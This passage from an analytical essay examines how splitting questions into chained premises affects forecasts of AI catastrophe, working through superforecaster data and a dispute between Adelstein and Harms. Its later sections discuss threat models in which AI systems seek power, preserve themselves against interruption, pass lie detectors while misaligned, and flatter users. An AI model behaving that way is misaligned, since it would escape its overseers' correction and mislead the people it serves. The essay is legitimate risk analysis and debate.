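Individual answers are a better guide. In September 2022, seventeen superforecasters gave all six answers and a single overall figure, leaving aside one whose entry averages two separate sets of forecasts. For thirteen of them, the product and the overall figure agree closely, so they too had probably multiplied. The other four are these:

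| Superforecaster | Product of the six answers | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

For both experts, the overall figure is very far from the product of their answers, but it equals the figure each gave for premise 5. They may have taken premise 5 to mean the total chance that humanity loses power, without assuming the earlier premises. If so, multiplying their answers is invalid. Of the two non-experts, one gave an overall figure higher than the product and the other gave a lower one.

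Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether the product of their probabilities for the six premises differed much from the probability they would have given to the same outcome without splitting it, and in which direction. This comparison addresses the objection directly, but the spreadsheet doesn't tabulate the answers. In any case, people who have just worked through six premises can't easily say what they would have thought without them.

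### Why 1% and 6% don't conflict

The superforecasters also answered some undivided questions in the second part of the project. Their median probability that AGI will exist by 2070 was 40%. If it does, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 loss of control over it will have caused human extinction or drastically curtailed humanity's potential. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for all six premises.

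The later deadline could account for the difference, since the undivided question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe. The superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043 and a 40% chance by 2070, so 28 of the 40 percentage points fall between those years. In most of the scenarios where AGI exists by 2070, it would therefore have had less than 27 years to cause a catastrophe before Carlsmith's deadline. The two answers would agree if just over two-fifths of the 2.4% fell before 2070 and nothing else differed.

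Two other differences affect the comparison between the 1% and the 2.4%. The superforecasters thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI by 2070, at 80% against 40%, perhaps because an APS system needs to beat the best humans only at some important tasks. A catastrophe caused by APS systems in a world without AGI could count towards the 1% but not the 2.4%, which makes 2.4% too low for a fair comparison. The undivided question also doesn't require that systems do a trillion dollars of damage or that alignment be hard, so it includes routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, which makes 2.4% too high.

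It would be even less fair to compare the superforecasters' chain with another group's undivided estimate, because who makes the forecast seems to matter more than whether they split it. Samotsvety, a forecasting team that Lifland helped to found and that has a strong record, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters gave 6% on nearly the same question, although theirs had a deadline of 2200 and covered only loss of control. Neither group split the question, but one figure is about six times the other. Eleven people contributed to Samotsvety's figure, with answers from 4% to 98%. The figure was 23% among the five who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, before they joined the team.

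Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about events decades away. He also regards premise 6 as largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill gives less reason to defer.

### A cleaner experiment

A fair test would randomly assign similar people to two groups and ask both about the same event, with the same deadline, definitions and information. One group would estimate the probability of the whole event. The other would estimate the probability of each step, and the researchers would multiply those estimates. Nobody should answer both ways, because people who see both figures tend to make them agree. Both groups should also have the same amount of time, or a benefit of longer thought might look like a benefit of splitting.

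Measuring accuracy requires events whose outcomes soon become known. Bills in a legislature would be suitable, since a bill has to get through committee, pass each chamber and be signed. The researchers could compare the forecasts with how often bills of that kind became law. A third group could estimate a chain with needless extra steps, such as each week the bill must survive in committee. If the overall probability fell much further for this group, the extra steps themselves would be lowering it. A fourth group could use the business students' method, estimating the probability of the outcome both with and without some related event.

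The same experiment could test Yudkowsky's charge that people condition poorly. Before a committee votes on a bill, some forecasters would estimate its chance of becoming law, assuming the committee passes it. Others would make the same estimate after the committee had passed it. Across all the bills that pass the committee, the average earlier estimate should match the share that become law. If only the earlier estimates were too low, forecasters would have failed to imagine success properly. If both sets were too low, that would point to timidity or a mistake about legislatures.

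*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* suggests a smaller experiment in which four forecasters share 70 questions, spend 20 minutes on each, and finish in under six hours. That would be a useful trial run, but it could miss a serious bias. In the model of middling answers, someone whose evidence supports 40% gets 29% from four sub-steps. With 35 split forecasts, chance alone would typically move the share of events that happen by about 8 points, so an 11-point gap between forecasts and outcomes could easily be luck. About 100 split forecasts would show the bias fairly clearly. Researchers would need nearer 500 to detect a drop from a true 5% to 3%, as in the model with eight sub-steps.

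AI forecasters could make an experiment of this size affordable. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested language models on 464 questions and found them more accurate than the crowd but less accurate than expert forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) gives approximate scores of 30 for the best AI forecasting system and 35 for professional human superforecasters, on a scale where the average person scores 0. Neither source compares split estimates with direct ones. But a researcher can give fresh copies of one model the same question in different forms, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

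Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (2026) argues that comparisons between AI and superforecasters mean little unless both face the same questions at the same time, with the same rules and information. If the researchers tested AI forecasters, they would have to use pending bills, because a model might already know how an old bill fared. A model may also not share human biases, so they would need to check any result on at least a smaller group of people.

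Researchers could measure how much splitting changes forecasts of AI catastrophe by asking one random group of superforecasters how likely all six premises are to be true by 2070 and asking another group for the six conditional probabilities. But to judge which answer is nearer the truth, they would have to rely on questions like the ones about bills, where forecasters have past cases to learn from.

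## A worked dispute: alignment by default and alignment by further work

Carlsmith and the superforecasters estimated the misalignment premise as one claim. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, split it in two in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks there is a 70% chance that ordinary training will leave AI systems without any catastrophic misalignment, which he calls alignment by default. If training doesn't do this, he thinks there is a 70% chance that people will solve the problem by other methods. Catastrophic misalignment requires both to fail, so his estimates imply a probability of 30% × 30% = 9%.

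Adelstein had published the review by 20 January 2026, when he revised one of its figures. Harms replied within about three weeks of that revision, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He accuses Adelstein of all three faults Yudkowsky described: poor conditioning, missed routes and middling probabilities.

### The five steps

Adelstein lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe, which happens only if all five fail. The probability given for each is conditional on the earlier ones having failed.

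| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2. Ordinary training aligns them | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| 3. Other methods align them | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| 4. People see the danger and shut the systems down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| 5. The systems are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

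In January, Adelstein raised his estimate for step 5, the chance that AI would be able to defeat humanity, from 70% to 80% after learning that a personal computer could probably run an advanced model. This raised his total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

Harms asked Adelstein what the steps meant, and the two agreed on a paraphrase. Step 1 has no deadline, so the 10% is the chance that humanity doesn't build such systems even in the very distant future, perhaps because of a global ban. Step 2 assumes only as much training as companies need to produce a powerful agent. Step 3 requires developers to both discover the new methods and use them. Step 4 requires a worldwide ban that slows development until someone solves alignment.

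Adelstein's steps 2 and 3 are about whether alignment will succeed, whereas Carlsmith's premise 3 is about how hard it is, so Adelstein's 9% and Carlsmith's 40% are estimates of different things.

Even at 2.6%, Adelstein thinks a misaligned superintelligence is much more likely to kill his readers than a car accident is, and he encourages them to work on alignment. But he takes the number of doubtful steps as a reason to reject near-certainty. He points out that even someone who gives each of the five safeguards a 90% chance of failing gets only a 59% chance that all five fail.

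### The reasons for each 70%

Adelstein's case for alignment by default relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second model scores highly. He expects that a system trained on human writing, and then rewarded for behaviour people like, will become something people like. He says existing models are friendly and haven't seriously considered taking over the world in the reasoning they write before answering. He also expects training to select strongly against attempts to harm humanity.

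Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how this could go wrong with a system that learns to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer red barns, but it might instead come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the system became much more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training with evolution. Evolution favoured people who left descendants but gave them a desire for sex, and people later invented contraception. Adelstein answers that evolution couldn't prepare for contraception, whereas developers can deliberately train a system in many kinds of situation.

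He offers nine reasons for hope about step 3. Developers can run a model repeatedly in the same situation to see what changes its behaviour. They can shape its drives by reinforcement learning, train it in many environments, and make it cautious and unambitious. They can look for hidden faults by examining its internal workings, reading its written reasoning, building a lie detector, or staging fake opportunities to misbehave. He also expects several years in which AI systems can help with alignment research.

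### Counting the same hope twice

Adelstein knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and denies committing it, because he explicitly assumes at each step that the earlier safeguards have failed. He argues that the later steps remain doubtful even then. If ordinary training fails, other methods still seem reasonably likely to work. If people build misaligned agents and get no warning, it still isn't guaranteed that everyone dies. He contrasts this with Silver's forecast, where a candidate who had passed three stages would very probably pass the rest.

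Harms accepts that Adelstein avoids the most obvious mistakes. But he thinks someone can call an estimate conditional and still rely on reasons that the condition has ruled out. Adelstein's list for step 3 includes reinforcement learning, even though step 3 applies only if the ordinary amount of it didn't work.

Harms also objects that detecting a system's plans to seize power doesn't fix the system. Developers could retrain it, but training has already failed once. They could decide not to build such systems, or shut them down, but Adelstein has already counted those possibilities in steps 1 and 4.

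These criticisms weaken several of the nine reasons without removing them. Step 2 covers only the training that companies need to make a capable agent. If that training fails, this doesn't show that much more training, or better training, would fail too. A reliable lie detector could also help with the repair by letting developers discard versions that merely appear aligned and keep the training methods that produced honest ones. Help from AI researchers is a new consideration at step 3, though Harms doubts that people could trust the results. He compares alignment to computer security, where checking 90% of a bank's software doesn't make the money safe.

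Harms also had to correct his own misreading of Adelstein. He had thought Adelstein meant human feedback in particular, and argued that companies might not even use it to make a superintelligence. A commenter suggested that Adelstein meant ordinary alignment methods in general, and Adelstein confirmed this. The broader meaning makes the 70% for step 2 easier to defend, because companies can use all their current methods, but it makes the 70% for step 3 harder to defend, because all those methods have failed by the time that step begins.

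Harms suggests merging the two steps into one with a 91% chance of success. Merging alone doesn't change the total risk, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.91, but it lets Adelstein check his figures. He could consider old and new alignment methods together and estimate the chance that at least one will work in time. If his answer were 80%, the total risk would be 5.8%, and he would have to explain why splitting the question had reduced it to 2.6%.

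Harms would rather use only two stages: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning, and if they do, things might still turn out fine. Regrouping the stages this way barely changes Adelstein's result. With his figures, the risk is 2.9% if people build superintelligence, or 3.0% if we also exclude the futures in which they shut it down. Harms thinks anyone who puts this risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed, so he must disagree with Adelstein's figures themselves.

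### Recalculating with dependent failures

To see how much poor conditioning could matter, suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, ordinary training has a 90% chance of failing and so do the other methods. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance of failing. Before anyone has tried either, the chance of failure for each is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30%,

which matches Adelstein's figures. But once ordinary training has failed, the chance that alignment is hard rises to 75%, and the chance that the other methods fail becomes

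0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

Putting 70% in place of the second 30% raises the total risk from 2.6% to 6.0%.

Step 4 may need a similar correction. If the other methods have failed, the systems may have passed the lie detectors and the staged temptations, which would make people less likely to catch them later. The companies that built them may also tend to ignore warnings. If the chance that people fail to shut the systems down rises from 40% to 70%, the total becomes 10.6%.

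| Assumption | Other methods fail | Shutdown fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelstein's figures | 30% | 40% | 2.6% |
| Other methods share the weakness of ordinary training | 70% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Shutdown also becomes less likely | 70% | 70% | 10.6% |
| Shutdown becomes more likely instead | 70% | 20% | 3.0% |

The last row is there because the failures could also alarm people. If researchers had tried everything they knew and openly admitted that it didn't work, governments might be more willing to impose a ban. Adelstein expects that dangerous systems will, for a period, try something terrible and fail. He thinks a large enough disaster would lead to a shutdown, as Chernobyl led to the shutdown of some nuclear power.

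Harms thinks a 60% chance of a successful shutdown is far too high. For a shutdown to succeed, the systems have to be frightening, and people have to notice, act together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms cites Adelstein's own remark that five things with an 80% chance each all happen only about a third of the time. That would put the chance of a failed shutdown at 67%, close to the 70% in the table.

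But this is also a multiplied chain, in which survival requires every step. A disaster frightening enough for everyone to notice would also make people more willing to act together, so the later conditional probabilities could be well above 80%. And the paraphrase Adelstein accepted requires only a ban that lasts until somebody solves alignment, not a permanent one.

Adelstein could accept the 6.0% without changing his general outlook. He divides opinion about AI into bands and puts himself among those who see a serious but unlikely risk, roughly 0.2–10%. In the next band, from 10% to 75%, AI should be by far the world's leading priority. The 10.6% would put him just inside that band, a position he already thinks someone could reasonably hold.

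The recalculation shows how large the error could be, but not that Adelstein made it. He might have started with a lower chance that the other methods would fail and raised it to 30% when he imagined ordinary training failing. His list of reasons is evidence against this, because several of them don't depend on ordinary training having failed.

### Surviving a hundred years at 99%

The charge of middling probabilities comes from a passage about other people's estimates. Adelstein acknowledges that people he respects are much more worried than he is, including Carl Shulman, who gives about 20%, and Lifland, who gives about a third. Adelstein replies that many of the steps remain uncertain when we take an outside view of each, so the total will still be near his own estimate. An outside view relies on general patterns, such as how often similar predictions come true, instead of the details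 of the case.

Harms thinks this reasoning is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He imagines someone who divides the next hundred years with a superintelligence into single years. This person knows nothing special about 2093, so a 99% chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable to them. If they say the same for every year, humanity's chance of surviving the century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of death.

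The mistake is in the conditioning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the superintelligence is safe, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and has a one in ten chance of killing everyone each year. Humanity's chance of surviving the first year is then 99%. But anyone alive at the start of 2093 would have lived with the superintelligence for 67 years, and if it were dangerous, the chance of surviving that long would be only about one in 1,200. They should therefore put their chance of surviving 2093 at about 99.999%. The risk over the whole century is 10% rather than 63%.

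This chain lists conditions for survival, so the mistake makes catastrophe look too likely. It would have the opposite effect in Adelstein's chain. Adelstein notes that giving every step 50% would yield 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which is close to his own total.

Even so, a reluctance to give extreme answers doesn't explain his low total of 2.6%. Three of his five probabilities of failure are below 50%, and this reluctance would have raised those. Correcting for it with the earlier model of middling answers lowers his total to 2.1%. Only someone who already believes that the safeguards will probably fail would think he was too timid.

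An outside view does less harm when people apply it to the whole question. Adelstein asks himself whether he is confident, at odds of 10 to 1, that Shulman's estimate is unreasonable. If he used those odds as weights, he would give Shulman's 20% a weight of 1/11 and his own 2.6% a weight of 10/11, and get 4.2%. He also cites superforecasters whose estimates are below 1%, but giving them some weight would lower his estimate by at most a couple of percentage points. A high estimate can raise it by far more, as Adelstein acknowledges.

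### Catastrophe among mostly aligned systems

Harms lists several routes that the five steps leave out. In one, a single power-seeking system could do enormous harm even if nearly all the others were aligned, perhaps by threatening humanity with a weapon that could kill all life. In another, people might gradually lose out to AI in economic competition, or give up what makes them human in order to keep up.

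These routes could matter a lot to Adelstein's total because he expects alignment to succeed in most futures. Steps 2 and 3 put 82% of futures in the aligned group (63% through ordinary training and 19% through other methods), and the chain includes no risk from that group. Each 1% of risk there would add 0.8 percentage points to his total, increasing it by almost a third. A 5% risk would raise the total to 6.7%, slightly higher than the first correction for dependent failures does.

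Whether 5% is reasonable depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. If one system can build an unstoppable weapon, a friendly majority may not help much, but if defence is easier, the majority could find and stop that system. Adelstein could also reply that step 2 already excludes some of these cases, since the agreed paraphrase says the systems pose no existential threat. He would then have to account for the danger from rare rogue systems in his 70%.

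Harms also mentions misuse, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon. Adelstein gives existential catastrophes of this sort a separate probability of about 8%. Harms argues that the book's title would still be true if everyone died this way, but Adelstein's 2.6%, like Carlsmith's 5%, covers only misalignment.

Finally, Harms says that nobody can list all the ways humans might lose power. That is a good reason to allow for unlisted ones, but there may also be unlisted ways to survive. Adelstein considered adding a probability for those ways to survive, which would have lowered his total, but decided against it.

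### How far conditioning can close the gap

The closest thing to a later rejoinder is a podcast debate between Adelstein and Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, released on 10 February 2026 as *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*. Shapira had told readers of Harms's reply that the debate was already recorded and that Harms had identified the problem with the stages better than Shapira had. Shapira calls the error a "Type 2 Conjunction Fallacy" and puts the chance of doom at 50%.

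The debate didn't change Shapira's mind, although he and Adelstein both thought a global pause in AI development might be necessary. They spent about seven minutes on the multiple-stage fallacy and well over an hour on what training does to AI systems and whether anyone could contain them. Adelstein thinks the success of current training suggests that later systems will remain compliant. Shapira expects companies to build what Doom Debates calls "goal engines", extremely powerful planners with a friendly personality on the surface.

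The arithmetic also suggests that training is the larger issue. Correcting for the failure of ordinary training can change only the later steps, and even if that failure made all of them certain, the total would be 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. To get from Adelstein's figures to near-certainty, one would also have to reject his 70% for alignment by default.

The next table assumes that someone builds superintelligence, since the book's thesis is about what follows if they do. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

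| Change | Risk if someone builds superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Adelstein's figures | 2.9% |
| Other methods and shutdown each have a 70% chance of failing | 11.8% |
| Ordinary training is certain to fail | 39% |
| Other methods are certain to fail | 56% |
| Shutdown is certain to fail | 80% |
| The systems are certain to be able to defeat humanity | 100% |

A risk of 100% would be about 35 times Adelstein's 2.9%. The dependent failures multiply the risk by about 4. The next two rows, on whether anyone can give AI systems the right goals, multiply it by almost 5, and the last two, on politics and the power of the systems, by 1.8. Conditioning could therefore explain a substantial part of the gap, but for someone who shares Adelstein's view of ordinary training, the risk stays below 12% even with generous corrections.

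Part of the gap also comes from comparing answers to different questions. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky is about 99% sure of catastrophe if people build a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, though he adds that Yudkowsky avoids giving such numbers. That question excludes the possibilities in steps 1 and 3. Without those steps, Adelstein's figures give 9.6%, or 24% if we also assume that nobody shuts the systems down. The difference between 24% and 99% can't come from poor conditioning between steps 2 and 3, because step 3 is no longer in the chain. Nearly all of it comes from Adelstein's estimate that ordinary training has a 30% chance of failing.

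Harms considers this the central disagreement. He thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that current models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. Training on human approval rewards a system for telling people what they want to hear, so a system trained by slaveholders would learn to defend slavery. A system can also pick up accidental features of its training examples along with the behaviour developers intended. In many tasks, a system does better if it keeps its computing power and avoids interruption. If what a system learns carries over to new situations, as Adelstein hopes, Harms expects a drive for power and its own safety to carry over too.

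Harms doubts that varied training would prevent this, because developers can't include technologies that nobody has invented. He gives the example of a human mind that has been copied into a computer and then rewrites itself to care only about accountancy. Almost nothing in a current model's training would show it how to treat such a being. Adelstein can answer that people haven't met one either, and that a system needs only enough good sense to avoid irreversible mistakes. A commenter under Harms's essay similarly argues that AI doesn't have to solve all of ethics before it is safe to use.

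Adelstein made a partial concession in private. When Harms cited cases of hostile or flattering chatbots, Adelstein replied, "It's not really that they were nice so much as that they weren't agentic." This weakens one of his reasons for the first 70%, because step 2 is about agents. If the friendliness of existing models had doubled his odds that ordinary training would work, removing that evidence lowers the odds from 7:3 to 7:6 and raises the chance that ordinary training fails from 30% to 46%. His total then rises to 4.0% with his original figures for the later steps, or to 16% with the figures for dependent failures.
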